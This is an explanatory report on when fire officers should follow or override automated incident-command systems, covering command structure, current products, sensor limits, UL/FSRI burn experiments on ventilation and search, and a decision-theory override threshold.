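# When a fire officer should follow an automated incident-command system and when to override it

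## Who commands a fire and what the automated systems do today

An automated incident-command system is software that proposes or sets the order of tasks at an emergency and assigns crews to them. Fire departments already use simpler software to sort emergency calls, map where fire engines are and forecast the spread of wildfires, and some designers also want a program to direct the work at the scene. There is little direct evidence on whether an officer should follow such a program or act on his or her own judgement, and no study found so far tests an automated commander at real building fires.

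Suppose a crew is searching the upper floor of a burning house for occupants. The system at the command post receives temperatures from detectors in two bedrooms and pictures from a drone over the roof. The readings are steady, and the crew receives a message to continue down the hall. The officer leading the crew feels heat through the hood, coming from a doorway that has no detector. It could be fire breaking through from below, or a pocket of hot smoke that will thin out as soon as the hose team downstairs gets water on the fire. The officer cannot see the display and has no time to go and look.

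Pulling the crew back would be an override, a deliberate human decision to do something other than what the system recommends or orders. Continuing despite the heat because the readings are steady would be deference, which means following the system's recommendation when one's own assessment is uncertain or differs. An officer who agrees with the advice and acts on it is not deferring. Nor is it an override when an officer acts differently because they never heard the message, though the incident log might record it as one.

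### From the emergency call to the end of the incident

The rules for who commands a fire are older than the automated systems. FireRescue1's *The evolution of incident command* traces the Incident Command System to the early 1970s, when a series of devastating California wildfires showed how badly agencies kept track of their crews and engines. FEMA, the US federal emergency agency, defines it as a standardised way to manage any kind of hazard on the scene, with an organisation that grows with the incident. The incident commander heads that organisation and is responsible for strategy, assigning tasks and crew safety.

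Authority over a fire starts in the dispatch centre, where a call-taker records the address and the problem and a dispatcher sends units. The dispatcher usually uses computer-aided dispatch, software that classifies the call and proposes which units to send. Before the 1970s nearly every centre did this work by hand. According to a 1984 guide from NIST, the US standards institute, agencies bought computers to take over parts of the job because towns had grown too large for dispatchers to remember all the street locations or keep the records up to date.

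Once the first crew arrives, authority over tactics passes to the responders at the scene. Under the procedures of Sierra Vista, Arizona, the first unit assesses the building, the fire and the people at risk (a "size-up") and reports by radio. A call that one or two units can handle needs no formal commander, though the first officer is still responsible for the functions of command. In FEMA's training exercise *Establish Command*, the first supervisor on the scene has to declare command openly, and every responder then works under a single command structure, which several agencies may share as a unified command.

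Command then passes to a more senior officer through a briefing. Under the City of San Diego's *Command Procedures*, the first battalion chief takes over only after the officer in charge has described, by radio or face to face, the fire's location and extent, the number of patients, the plan, the crews' progress and any threats to their safety. A program that proposed the next task would need the same information, and several of these items exist only in what people at the scene have told each other.

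Under Firehouse's *Fireground Operations*, the first officer becomes a division supervisor after the handover and continues with his or her original plan. The chief takes over everything else, including calling further alarms, holding units in reserve, covering the empty stations and appointing a safety officer. The safety officer advises the commander but may also stop an unsafe operation, according to BCcampus, a Canadian publisher of open textbooks. Late in the incident, crews begin overhaul, opening up the structure to look for hidden fire. Under *Incident Command*, a guideline from the volunteer department Ponderosa VFD, the commander stays in charge until another officer takes over or the incident ends.

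Automated systems are entering a chain of command in which people already disagree about who may depart from instructions. Officers have long had some discretion. Humberside Fire and Rescue Service's *Incident Command Policy* (2024) lets commanders in that part of England depart from a procedure when they can justify another course. The matter is less settled for firefighters without a command role. NFCC's *Ineffective decision-making by non-command personnel* (2026) responds to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, which asked the UK's fire chiefs to consider whether services should discourage firefighters from departing from instructions on their own initiative.

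### Four levels of automation

How significant an override is depends on what the software does. At the first level, it displays information, such as a map of engine locations or a temperature reading from inside the house. At the second, it makes forecasts, such as the time to flashover, when most combustible items in a room ignite almost simultaneously. At the third, it recommends a task, and perhaps a crew to do it, and waits for a person to accept. At the fourth, it orders a crew to do the task without anyone's approval.

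An officer can doubt a temperature reading or a forecast, but neither includes an instruction, so the officer still decides what to do. An officer can reject a recommendation by doing something else, but may have to explain the decision afterwards. When the system issues an order, the crew carries it out unless somebody stops them, so distraction, hesitation or a dead radio makes the system's plan more likely to go ahead.

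The same message can also be a recommendation to one person and an order to another. Suppose the software recommends the hallway search to a busy incident commander, who finds it reasonable and radios it to the crew. The officer in the hallway, who feels the heat, receives it as the commander's order and may not know that a program wrote it. A department can therefore keep a human in the loop without giving that officer any say.

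Smith and Falkestein-Smith (2026) suggest in *AI risk management* that departments should scrutinize a system more closely the more autonomous it is, an idea they take from how US regulators class medical devices and nuclear plant automation. They also rank tasks by consequence, with life safety at the top. By both measures, a program that sends a crew down a hallway needs far more testing than a tablet map, though they add that failures in low-priority functions can also do harm.

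### Products in use, announcements and patent applications

Most of the tools commanders use at a fire today display information. Tablet Command, an iPad program, lets a commander drag icons of fire engines to the scene on screen, work through checklists and time-stamp each step. By the company's own count, 1,500 agencies and 60,000 people in the United States and Canada use it (Watch Duty and Tablet Command, 2026). According to Firehouse's *Incident Command*, current and former firefighters run a competitor, Batt3, and developed its ICx digital board because they knew the limits of handwritten ones.

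Qwake's C-THRU system puts sensors on firefighters and vehicles and gives the commander live data from inside the incident, according to Qwake's chief executive, Sam Cossman, in an announcement by webAI (2026). webAI is to supply Qwake with predictive software, and the partners' first project is a tool, not yet available, to forecast when an incident will escalate. The descriptions of both the current system and the planned tool rest on the companies' own statements.

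Fire departments use forecasting mainly for wildfires and for planning. Several departments in Central Texas, including Westlake, Lake Travis and Pflugerville, have adopted a wildfire-spread model. One user said it improves decisions about where to put resources and whether to add staff, according to KXAN's *Central Texas fire departments adopt AI modeling tool*. Columbia, Missouri, pays about $40,000 a year for Darkhorse Emergency, which it began using in July 2025. The program combines 911 calls with neighbourhood demographics, water supply and road conditions. The fire chief, Brian Schaeffer, uses it to test what-if cases such as the best site for a new station, Rebore reports in *Columbia Fire Department turns to AI to strengthen emergency response*. Such decisions can be made over months, and a bad forecast puts nobody in immediate danger. When he took the job in 2024, Schaeffer described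 a system that would suggest the quickest response to a live call, but he told Fernandes, in *New Columbia fire chief plans AI use to optimize response times*, that "humans make the decision."

Forecasting for building fires is still at the research stage. Andy Tam's group at NIST has developed a model that predicts flashover from fire detector temperatures. Tam told Fire Fighting in Canada's *Cover Stories* (2025) that commanders would ideally hear its output as recommendations through headphones, since a tablet would be too much on top of the data they already handle. Canadian chiefs had doubts. Steve Dongworth in Calgary asked how anyone could know that the tool had reliable data about events that nobody survives. Richard Liebmann in Montreal worried about the load on commanders and the cost. Scott Ramey, the assistant chief in Halifax, is working on a more modest model that detects mayday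 calls in radio traffic and alerts the commander by sound or vibration.

Computer-aided dispatch is the established example of software that makes recommendations, but it makes them before anyone has reached the fire. The examples at the scene are demonstrations. Caltech's *mITRAR using AI to orchestrate a rapid response to wildfires* describes one in which a sensor detected smoke and a scouting drone flew over to assess it. The mITRAR software then offered several possible responses, and a person chose to send a heavy-lift drone with water. Several Southern California fire agencies watched the demonstration.

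Patent applications describe systems higher on the automation scale than current products. In Smart Response Technologies' *Intelligent Command and Control Stack* (2024), one model infers the state of the incident from video, speech and sensor data. A language model then compares that state with a response plan containing template commands and generates recommended commands. For a wildfire, these might be to cut a fire break, clear an area or send a drone for new images.

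An April 2024 patent application from Team Wildfire Inc. comes closer to an automated order. It claims software that automatically writes a plan for deploying particular equipment to particular places and sends it to a command post. The company told the patent office that this would remove the need for a commander to interpret a fire forecast. The examiner issued a final rejection, partly on the ground that the claims describe an abstract idea on an ordinary computer, and also noted that they don't require the equipment to fight a fire. The text of the rejection appears on the Prosecution Insights page *AI-Based Allocation of Wildfire Management Resources*. The claims go no further than sending the plan to the command post, and neither application is evidence that a working system exists.

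The United Arab Emirates makes the boldest official claims. Jassim Al Marzooqi, director general of its new Federal Authority for Ambulance and Civil Defence, told Gulf News that the authority is reorganising its operations around agentic AI, software that can act with some independence. The projects shown at its forum in Dubai are more modest, and all of them gather information. Kashif is a drone that would enter a burning building ahead of the crew, map it in three dimensions and use radar to find trapped people. Najda is a wristband that alerts the team leader when a firefighter's vital signs become abnormal. Athar sends small drones and rovers into collapsed buildings. Essa Al Mutawa of Dubai Civil Defence said these are proof-of-concept models that must be evaluated and piloted before deployment, although Al Marzooqi said other drones and robots already help crews.

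A brief search found no fire service that lets software issue fireground orders without human approval. The search was too small to rule one out, and a department could run a trial without publicising it. Public statements tend to favour human control. In *Using AI on the fireground*, the CFA, the volunteer-based fire service of Victoria, Australia, insists that technology must never replace the skill and judgement of its people. The service is testing whether cameras and algorithms can help aim the water cannon on a moving tanker, but that project would automate only the nozzle, and the crew would still take orders from an officer. At a 2026 fire leaders' conference, the speaker Dan Chuparkoff urged chiefs to hand over routine work and leave decisions to people, according to the summary at the top of FireRescue1's *AI is an assistant, not an automator* (2026).

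A department might not need new software to move to the top level, because a chief who requires officers to follow a tool's recommendations has turned them into orders. Firehouse's *AI for Today's Fire Service* raises the question of who decides when a tool goes from "suggested" to "required". It advises departments to write down what AI may never decide alone, with life safety and deployment as possible examples.

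### What the sensors register and what the officer feels

NIST's *Electronic Safety Equipment* summarises tests in which NIST researchers put handheld fire radios in a stream of hot air. Every radio held its frequency after 25 minutes at 100 °C, but all of them had drifted off frequency after 15 minutes at 160 °C, and some stopped transmitting during the tests. A sensor that depends on a similar link could stop reporting when its readings are most needed.

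Thermal imagers measure surface temperatures, so they can understate the heat beneath a floor. NIST ran four full-scale burns under a wooden floor and pointed three commercial imagers at the top of it from a doorway. The temperature at the ceiling below the floor passed 600 °C, but the imagers showed only a small rise because the boards and floor covering insulated the upper side. The researchers concluded that imagers alone cannot show whether a floor will hold. A program using those images could have sent a crew across the floor.

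Commanders also lack a dependable way to track their people indoors. NIST found that no single tracking technology worked in every kind of building. The NIST page is no longer current, but a campaign by fire service leaders called Find Them Now is still pressing US regulators for a solution, according to the news pages of Firehouse's *Incident Command* section. Commanders get much of their other information by voice, and software transcribes degraded radio audio poorly. *How Watch Duty is using Gemini to get wildfire alerts out faster* (Google, 2026) reports that a tool Google engineers developed with the wildfire alert service cut the word error rate on such audio from 38% to 22.34%, which still leaves about one error in every four or five words. Watch Duty's volunteers verify a fire before they send an alert, but a crew waiting for a task has less time to check.

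The officer in the hallway has a narrower view, but in some ways a better one. Smoke hides most of the floor, and nobody on one side of the building can see what the fire is doing on the other. Heat can also damage the mask. When NIST exposed eight breathing-mask facepieces to propane burns and furnished townhouse fires, three of the lenses degraded. An officer who feels heat through the hood may be feeling it late, because protective clothing delays the sensation. But from the doorway the officer can notice a soft floor, a sound behind a wall or a crew member who has begun to tire, and the house may have no sensor that records any of these.

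The commander outside knows more about the whole incident than the crews inside do, and gets much of that information by radio. In *Strengthening police and fire coordination to keep scenes safe*, Attwood, Lago and colleagues describe an apartment fire on 7 January 2025, drawing on an investigation by NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety research. A crew outside the apartment radioed their driver to send water to the hose, but nobody heard them because arriving units had filled the channel. A firefighter went back to speak to the driver, and on the way a resident confronted him and started a fight. The others went in without water, the fire grew, and a senior captain and two firefighters were seriously burned. A program that relied on that radio channel for its information could not have detected that the hose was dry.

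In the opening example, the steady temperatures come from two bedrooms and don't show how hot it is at the doorway. Nor can the officer tell from the heat at the doorway what is happening at the back of the building, where the drone may have a clear view of the fire. The officer's assessment can therefore differ from the system's even when what the officer felt and what the system measured are both accurate. The officer would most need to know why the system has raised no alarm, but a detector in a cool room, a failed detector and a room with no detector can all look the same on a screen unless the designer has marked the difference.

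## Burn experiments: why the order of attack, ventilation and search matters

The heat the officer feels at the doorway may come from another crew's actions on the far side of the house. If that crew breaks a window, the fire gets more air, and the hallway can become much hotter within a few minutes. Most of the evidence for this comes from test burns of furnished houses, run mainly by the Fire Safety Research Institute (FSRI), the fire research arm of the US safety organisation UL.

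### How a house fire runs short of air

A fire on a sofa starts with more air than it can use. Its size depends on how much of the furniture is alight, so researchers call it fuel-limited. Hot smoke spreads along the ceiling into every open room and deepens until it surrounds the flames. The fire then lacks oxygen and becomes ventilation-limited. According to FSRI's *Fire Service Summary Report*, the fire begins to die down once the oxygen around it falls from the normal 21% to about 16%, though the level varies, mainly with room temperature.

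The house is still dangerous, because it holds hot gas that would burn if it had air. Ventilation means opening doors, windows or roofs to release heat and smoke, but every opening also lets air in. At a front door, fresh air flows in along the floor while smoke flows out at the top. The fire then grows again, and unless someone closes the door or applies water, it reaches flashover.

Crews may see little of this from the street. In one of FSRI's burns, the smoke leaking from cracks in the house turned from black to grey and had stopped ten seconds later, though the living room was still at roughly 430 °C. A drone camera would then have shown little sign of fire. FSRI advises crews to treat every fire as ventilation-limited until they have proof that it isn't.

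Older fire-growth curves could also cause errors in a program. In an appendix to its standard 1710, NFPA (2016), the US fire-standards body, shows a room without sprinklers reaching flashover at about ten minutes. Zevotek explains in *The Complexity of Ventilation-Limited Fires* that the traditional growth curve in many training manuals left out the loss of oxygen. A program that set its deadlines by such a curve would not account for the lull or the second growth after someone opens the door.

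A flow path is the route by which air reaches the fire and hot gas leaves it. Hot gas moves from the fire, where the pressure is higher, towards any opening where it is lower, so anyone between the two is in its path. A new opening elsewhere can reverse the flow. Firehouse's *Coordinated Fire Attack*, written by FSRI researchers, describes two burns in which a crew opened the front door. In a one-storey house with a kitchen fire, the open door drew more hot gas through the dining and living rooms. In a two-storey house with a bedroom fire and open windows upstairs, the door only let in fresh air, which flowed up the stairs to the fire. That air could have helped anyone on the stairs, but only if water had reached the fire quickly.

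### What the burns measured

UL built two furnished houses inside a laboratory in Illinois. One was a single-storey house of 111 square metres with eight rooms, and the other was a two-storey, open-plan house of 297 square metres. Kerber's *Mastering Ventilation to Decrease Firefighter Injuries and Deaths* describes 15 burns in them. UL lit a sofa, waited eight minutes in the smaller house or ten in the larger, and then opened different combinations of doors and windows. On average, firefighters would have had 1 minute 40 seconds in the smaller house and 3 minutes 20 seconds in the larger before they needed water on the fire or had to leave.

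Conditions seemed calm for much of that interval because the fire was still drawing in air. In many burns, less than ten seconds after the temperature in the fire room began to rise steeply, firefighters could no longer have stayed there. An officer who waited to feel the change before overriding an order to continue would often have acted too late.

The *Fire Service Summary Report* covers 17 later burns in two houses of the same sizes, nine in the one-storey house and eight in the two-storey. This time the researchers also opened holes in the roof. Every hole, even one measuring 1.2 by 2.4 metres, brought on flashover sooner, although many firefighters expect roof openings to relieve the heat. The larger holes improved conditions only once water was on the fire. Pulling the front door nearly shut, to the width of a hose, kept the house cooler than leaving it wide open.

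With modern furniture, flashover came about two minutes after the opening, compared with more than eight minutes with older furniture. Only one of the 17 burns used older furniture, so the exact ratio is unreliable. In Kerber's comparison of two well-ventilated rooms, the room with modern furniture also flashed over sooner, in under four minutes compared with more than 29 for the room with older furniture.

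Closed doors would have made a large difference to anyone trapped inside. In 15 of the 17 burns, FSRI could compare an open bedroom with a closed one next to it. In 11 of those burns, heat or carbon monoxide in the open bedroom passed the survivable limit before the simulated arrival of the fire crew. In the other four, it passed the limit between six seconds and about five minutes after arrival. FSRI describes the closed bedroom as survivable throughout, but its tables list two burns in which carbon monoxide passed the limit there more than five minutes after the crew arrived. Kerber adds that a hollow wooden door held back a fully developed fire for five minutes. Working independently of UL, the Dutch institute NIPV also found in *Smoke propagation in residential buildings* that a closed door limits the spread of smoke, although smoke also rises through ventilation ducts and wall sockets.

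Whether the bedroom door is open or closed therefore matters a great deal when choosing between searching at once and waiting for water. Someone asleep behind a closed door can probably survive long enough for a coordinated attack. In bedrooms with open doors, conditions became unsurvivable after an average of 7 minutes 30 seconds, about when a crew might arrive. The commander cannot tell from outside whether the door is closed, and a temperature sensor in the living room cannot detect it.

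Small amounts of water lowered temperatures quickly. The crews in the 17 burns sprayed about 95 litres from outside, in 15 seconds. A minute after they stopped, temperatures had fallen by an average of 40% in the fire room and 22% in the rooms around it. (FSRI's figures for one of the burns show that it calculates these percentages from absolute zero, so the percentage falls would be larger in Celsius.) In one burn with a fire in an upstairs bedroom, the hallway outside the bedroom cooled from 134 °C to 40 °C in ten seconds.

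FSRI then ran experiments in real buildings awaiting demolition. The 40 burns that Firehouse describes took place in single-family homes (20 burns), apartments (13) and a strip mall (7). FSRI's *New Online Training Addresses Coordination of Suppression and Ventilation in Single-Family Homes* (2022) gives the number of houses as eight. In one apartment burn, the crew entered and began spraying within seven seconds after the bedroom window was opened, and temperatures did not rise anywhere outside that bedroom. In two of the strip mall burns, about 90 seconds passed between opening the roof and applying water, and flames rose through the holes while the interior grew hotter. The researchers declined to set an exact time limit between ventilation and water because conditions vary too much from fire to fire.

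The later burns tested search tactics. FSRI's *Analysis of Search and Rescue Tactics in Single-Story Single-Family Homes Part III* (2022) draws on 21 burns in two identical four-bedroom houses, with fires in bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms. When searchers went in before crews put water on the fire, closing off the room they were in reduced the heat and toxic gas for them and for any occupant. Opening an outside window in the closed-off room then reduced both further. Occupants also fared better when rescuers kept them low on the way out. FSRI's *New Report on Search & Rescue Tactics in Single‑Story Homes* (2026), based on ten burns, warns that conditions in rooms far from the fire can keep getting worse after crews have controlled it.

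### What an officer can infer from sudden heat

UL's researchers saw no sign that spraying from outside pushed fire through a house towards a crew on the other side, as some firefighters believe it can. After discussing real incidents with the firefighters involved, the researchers proposed other explanations for what the crews had experienced. The crew may have left a door open behind them, which gave the fire air. A wide spray may have stopped hot gas from escaping. The crew's protective clothing may have absorbed all the heat it could hold and begun to pass it on to them. Or a hose team may have put out the fire in one room and let air through to a second burning room that was short of it.

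All four would feel much the same to the officer in the hallway, but they call for different actions, such as closing a door, narrowing the spray or leaving. An officer who is right about the heat may still be wrong about its cause, and an incident-command system with a record of which doors the crews had opened could help identify it. Crews fight most house fires by advancing a hose from inside, but no team did so in these ventilation burns, so the burns don't rule out every account that firefighters give.

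The experiments also provide little evidence about how commanders make decisions. The researchers knew the floor plan, lit the fire themselves, had instruments throughout the house and decided in advance what the crews would do. Nobody had to find the fire, interpret a broken radio message or choose between two trapped people. The researchers used temperature and gas readings to calculate the effects on hypothetical victims. The results support particular tactics under particular conditions, but they don't show whether an officer or a program would choose those tactics at a real fire.

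### One house fire, minute by minute

This case is invented, but the fire behaves as fires did in the UL burns. A sofa catches fire in the living room of a closed one-storey house. Within five minutes the fire is short of air. The first engine, which carries hose and a water tank, arrives at eight minutes with an officer, a driver and two firefighters. A neighbour says a woman is asleep in the back bedroom. A second engine is one minute away, and a ladder truck with a search crew is 90 seconds away.

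At 8:00, the officer sizes up the fire, looking for the fire room, open doors and windows, a basement entrance and any sign of people. This requires only being there with a working radio, though the officer should walk round the house if possible. A plan based only on the emergency call may send the hose to the wrong side, but a three-minute size-up lets the fire burn for three more minutes.

**8:30, water supply.** The driver can start with the water in the engine's tank. US engines carry at least 1,140 litres, and crews in 31 of FSRI's residential burns used an average of 550 litres for the main attack, and never more than 970. At the flow those crews used, 1,140 litres lasts two minutes. The second engine should connect to a hydrant, and its driver needs to know where the hydrant is and whether it works. Sending the first crew to connect the hydrant before the attack would delay water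 on the fire, but if the connection is made too late, the tank could run out with people inside. The Wilmington, North Carolina, Fire Department's *Incident Command and Operational Guidelines* (2019) tell crews to lay a supply hose to the nearest hydrant even when they are only investigating smoke.

**9:15, first hose line.** Before anyone opens the front door, the hose must be filled with water and the crew must know where the fire is and how to reach it. They open the door at 9:30 and pull it nearly closed behind the nozzle. Water reaches the sofa at 9:50. If they had opened the door on arrival and then gone back for the hose, flashover could have occurred as they went in. Spraying through the living room window might have put water on the fire even sooner.

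**10:10, ventilation.** Two firefighters from the second engine open the living room window after the hose team reports water on the fire. Before opening it, they need that report, the location of the fire and the positions of everyone inside. Opening the window twenty seconds earlier would have fed the fire. Waiting several minutes would leave smoke and toxic gas in the house with the woman. A crew on the roof can cut the hole early and leave the cover in place until the commander calls for ventilation.

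At 10:15, the truck crew begins the primary search, the first rapid search for occupants, often made while the fire is still burning. They enter through the back bedroom window and close the bedroom door at once. They need to know where the woman was last seen, where the fire is and how they will get out. FSRI's *Tactical Consideration 5* (2023) warns that entering an open room through a window before there is water on the fire creates a flow path towards the searchers. Waiting is also dangerous, because the woman may already have breathed too much smoke.

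**At 18:00, the secondary search begins.** A fresh crew slowly checks every room again, including wardrobes and the spaces behind doors. The fire should be under control, and the crew needs a record of what the first team covered. Starting earlier takes people away from the hose or the primary search, but a delay leaves anyone the first team missed in toxic air for longer.

Crews begin overhaul at 25:00, once they have finished both searches and someone has checked the structure and the air. They need to know where the fire travelled and which areas an investigator wants left alone. If they start too early, they can destroy evidence or bring down a weakened ceiling. The fire can start again if they stop too soon.

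### The scheduling problem

A program that assigned these tasks would have to keep track of a limit that nobody can observe. Let *d* be the time at which the door opens, *w* the time at which water reaches the fire and *L* the time from the opening until the house becomes too dangerous for firefighters. If the crew goes in through that door, the plan needs

*w* − *d* < *L*.

In Kerber's burns, *L* averaged 100 seconds in the one-storey house and 200 seconds in the two-storey house. If a crew with water in the hose needs 40 seconds to get from the door to the fire, it has an average margin of 60 seconds in the one-storey house. If the hose is empty when the door opens and takes 75 seconds to fill, *w* − *d* rises to 115 seconds, which exceeds the average *L* for that house. Even a plan that kept *w* − *d* below the average would fail in some fires, because *L* varies. A hotter house, an opening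 closer to the fire or an already broken window shortens *L*. The program would therefore have to choose *d* to keep the probability that *w* − *d* reaches *L* acceptably low, and a flashover forecast would be one input to that estimate.

Time since ignition is a poor substitute for *L*. In two FSRI burns with the front door open, a kitchen fire reached flashover at 7 minutes (*Experiment 10*) and a family-room fire in a different house reached it at 3 minutes 50 seconds (*Experiment 2*). The commander at a real fire also rarely knows when it started.

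Crews should ventilate only once water is being applied to the fire, or within seconds of it. Searchers can enter before then if they can close a door between themselves and the fire; otherwise they should have a hose line. A crew can do only one job at a time, and how long each job takes depends on the crew's size. The firefighters' union IAFF reports that in more than 60 controlled burns, crew size substantially affected the ability to protect lives and property in a two-storey house. The union has an interest in larger crews, but a program that assumed four people when three had arrived would still get its timings wrong.

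An automated system would also have to work with facts it cannot confirm, including the position of interior doors, the number of people inside and whether a crew has finished its task. A radio report of "water on the fire" could mean that the nozzle is open or that the flames are out. An instruction to open the door once the hose has water is therefore safer than an instruction to open it at 9:30, because a kink in the hose could delay the water. Standing assignments also help when the radio fails. Northern Virginia's *Single Family Dwelling Manual* (2018) sets standard tactics for engine, truck and rescue crews, so each can predict roughly what the others will do. An officer who overrides the plan without telling anyone can shorten *L* for people in another room.

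### When either order is defensible

Suppose the woman is standing at the back bedroom window when the first engine arrives, and no other crew will be there for two minutes. The officer can send the firefighters to the living room window with the hose or to the bedroom window to get her out, but doesn't have enough people to do both well.

Putting water on the fire first would cool most of the house and protect anyone else inside. It would also take perhaps a minute, during which the woman could collapse out of sight and crews would then have to search for her. Going to her first makes use of the one thing nobody doubts, which is where she is. She could also leave through the window without passing through the fire room. FSRI's *Tactical Consideration 8* (2023) recommends avoiding that room when a rescue is made before water is applied. But if the bedroom door is open, opening the window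 could draw the fire's heat towards her and the rescuers.

The better order depends largely on that door. Light smoke behind the woman suggests that it is closed, which favours the rescue. If thick smoke is pouring past her, the door is probably open, and both the fire and the wait are more dangerous. Rescuers who get in and close the door may do better to stay with her until the hose team has cooled the house than to carry her out through the smoke, according to FSRI's *Tactical Consideration 9* (2023). A program's recommendation to start with water and an officer's decision to go to the window could both be sound given the information available to each, so a reviewer could not fairly call either a mistake just because they differed.

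### After the flames are out

The ventilation burns offer little guidance on this stage because some ended about a minute after the test spray. Fire can smoulder inside walls, floors and attics long after the room looks safe. Crews find it by looking for heat and discoloration and by opening up suspect areas with a filled hose at hand. A thermal imager helps, but insulation can hide a fire behind a wall, as the floor covering hid the heat in NIST's tests.

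A building can also collapse late in an incident, because fire weakens beams, hose water adds weight and crews may cut into something that was holding up the rest. A floor may be unable to bear a person even when no flames are visible, so someone has to inspect the structure before more people go in. A program that marked the incident as under control and released the safety officer would remove the person most likely to notice a sagging ceiling.

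Smouldering material gives off carbon monoxide, which stops the blood from carrying enough oxygen. Polyurethane foam, nylon and wool can also release hydrogen cyanide, which prevents cells from using the oxygen they get. A low carbon monoxide reading doesn't rule out cyanide, so crews need to measure both. They should keep breathing apparatus on at least until readings are safe in the rooms where people are working, and measure again after pulling down a ceiling, because that can release trapped gas. Even when the readings are safe, the air may contain fine soot and other toxic substances that the meter doesn't detect, which is a reason to keep masks on throughout overhaul. In FSRI's search burns, ventilating the house after the attack brought gas levels back to normal sooner.

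Soot on clothing and skin contains substances that can cause cancer. Crews should brush or rinse their gear before taking off their masks, bag it for washing and clean their skin as soon as they can. If they wait until they return to the station, they carry the soot into the cab. A dispatch screen may show a crew as available while they are still cleaning up. If a program then sent them to the next fire, they would either finish cleaning and arrive later, or leave at once and spread the contamination.

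Investigators need burn patterns and objects near the origin left in place, but the overhaul crew may have to open a wall that bears those patterns to stop hidden fire. Photographing the wall first and cutting a smaller hole can meet both needs. Investigators also need to know how the fire got its air, because FSRI's *Impact of Fixed Ventilation on Fire Damage Patterns in Full-Scale Structures* (2019) links the damage to where oxygen entered. Even a door left open by someone escaping can change the damage. An automated log of when each door and window opened would be useful evidence if it distinguished windows broken by crews from those broken by the fire.

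## Decision theory: when an override does less harm than following

A fire officer has to decide whether to follow the system's recommendation before anyone knows if it is right. Following a wrong recommendation can hurt people, and so can rejecting a right one. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, gives a rule for weighing these two mistakes.

A recommendation is wrong if the officer's own alternative would do less harm in the actual conditions inside the building. Let *p* be the probability that the recommendation is wrong, given everything the officer knows. Let *F* be the extra harm from following a wrong recommendation instead of overriding it, and let *R* be the extra harm from overriding a right one instead of following it.

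An officer who follows the recommendation risks *F* with probability *p*, so the expected extra harm is *pF*. An officer who overrides it risks *R* with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected extra harm is (1 − *p*)*R*. Overriding is better when

*pF* > (1 − *p*)*R*.

Adding *pR* to both sides gives *p*(*R* + *F*) > *R*, so the officer should override when

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *F*).

The right-hand side is the override threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so the officer has to judge how many times worse one mistake is than the other, but doesn't have to assign a value to a life. The threshold is 10% if *F* is nine times *R*, 50% if they are equal, and 90% if *R* is nine times *F*.

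Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating one who does not. Replacing *B* with *F* and *H* with *R* gives the override threshold. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat for malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

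Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same harm twice. If doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent, the probability of disease and the harm are no longer independent. An officer would make the same mistake by calling an order to stay "wrong" only if somebody got burned, because a crew can stay in a hallway it should have left and escape injury by luck.

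### How much a cue should change the officer's mind

Suppose, for illustration, that the system's recommendations are wrong 10% of the time, and the officer feels heat from a doorway that has no detector. This cue occurs in 60% of the system's errors and in 5% of its correct calls. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 100 are wrong and 900 are right, so the cue accompanies 60 wrong ones and 45 right ones. When the officer feels the heat, the probability *p* that the recommendation is wrong is therefore 60/105, or 57%.

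A weaker cue, such as thickening smoke, might occur with 60% of the 100 wrong recommendations and 40% of the 900 correct ones. It would then accompany 60 wrong recommendations and 360 correct ones, so *p*, the probability that a recommendation is wrong when the cue is present, is 60/420, or 14%.

| Cue | *p* | Threshold 10% | Threshold 50% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (60% of errors, 5% of correct calls) | 57% | Override | Override | Follow |
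| Weak (60% of errors, 40% of correct calls) | 14% | Override | Follow | Follow |

Each cue occurs in 60% of the errors, so an officer who remembered only the errors would find the two cues equally alarming. A related mistake is base rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common something is. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning et al., 2025) gives the example of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it.

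A missing cue is also evidence. If the officer would normally notice the heat and doesn't, *p* falls from 10% to about 4%. Two strong cues would raise *p* to 94%, enough to pass even the highest threshold, but only if they were independent. A second firefighter who feels heat from the same doorway adds little, because one pocket of hot gas could explain both reports.

### Staying and leaving

In the opening example, the system recommends staying in the hallway and the officer wants to leave. *F* is the harm of keeping the crew in a hallway that is about to become deadly, and *R* is the harm of giving up a search that could have continued safely. Suppose *F* is 90 units. If the house is almost certainly empty, leaving unnecessarily loses some time and property, so *R* might be 10 units. The threshold is then 10%, and even the weak cue justifies leaving.

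Now suppose a neighbour has reported a child upstairs. If the child is alive and no other crew can reach her in time, leaving a safe hallway could lead to her death. *R* might then rise by 80 units, from 10 to 90, which raises the threshold to 50%, so the weak cue no longer justifies leaving. If the officer thinks there is an even chance that a living child is within reach, *R* is 10 + ½ × 80 = 50 and the threshold is 36%. The strong cue justifies leaving in all three cases.

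Withdrawal is therefore not always the cautious choice. Under the firefighter safety maxim in NFCC's *The foundation for incident command* (2024, since archived), commanders accept more risk when their crews can achieve more, but limit high-risk activities to those that could save life or prevent rapid and significant escalation. Leaving can also be dangerous if the way out is hotter than the hallway.

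When the system recommends leaving and the officer wants to stay, *F* is now the harm of leaving when the crew could have stayed, and *R* is the harm of staying when the hallway is about to become deadly. In the nearly empty house, the threshold is 90/(90 + 10), or 90%, so even a strong cue that the hallway is safer than the system estimates would not justify staying. With an even chance of a living child, the threshold is 64%, still above the 57% that the cue supports. If the officer knows that the child is alive and within reach, the threshold is 50%, and staying does less expected harm.

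The system's error rate may also differ between the two recommendations. A designer who wanted to protect crews might set it to recommend leaving early, even though this would cause many false alarms. If 40% of its recommendations to leave were unnecessary, the strong cue would raise *p* to 89%. That would justify staying when there was an even chance of saving the child, but not in the nearly empty house.

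### The case for overriding

The officer may have noticed something the system cannot detect, and people can sometimes use such knowledge well. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a risk score that helps staff screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score it displayed was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The best objection to relying on heat as a cue is that crews feel it at most house fires, including those where the order to stay is right. The disagreement is about how much the cue raises *p*, and there are no records to settle it because no automated commanders are known to be in service.

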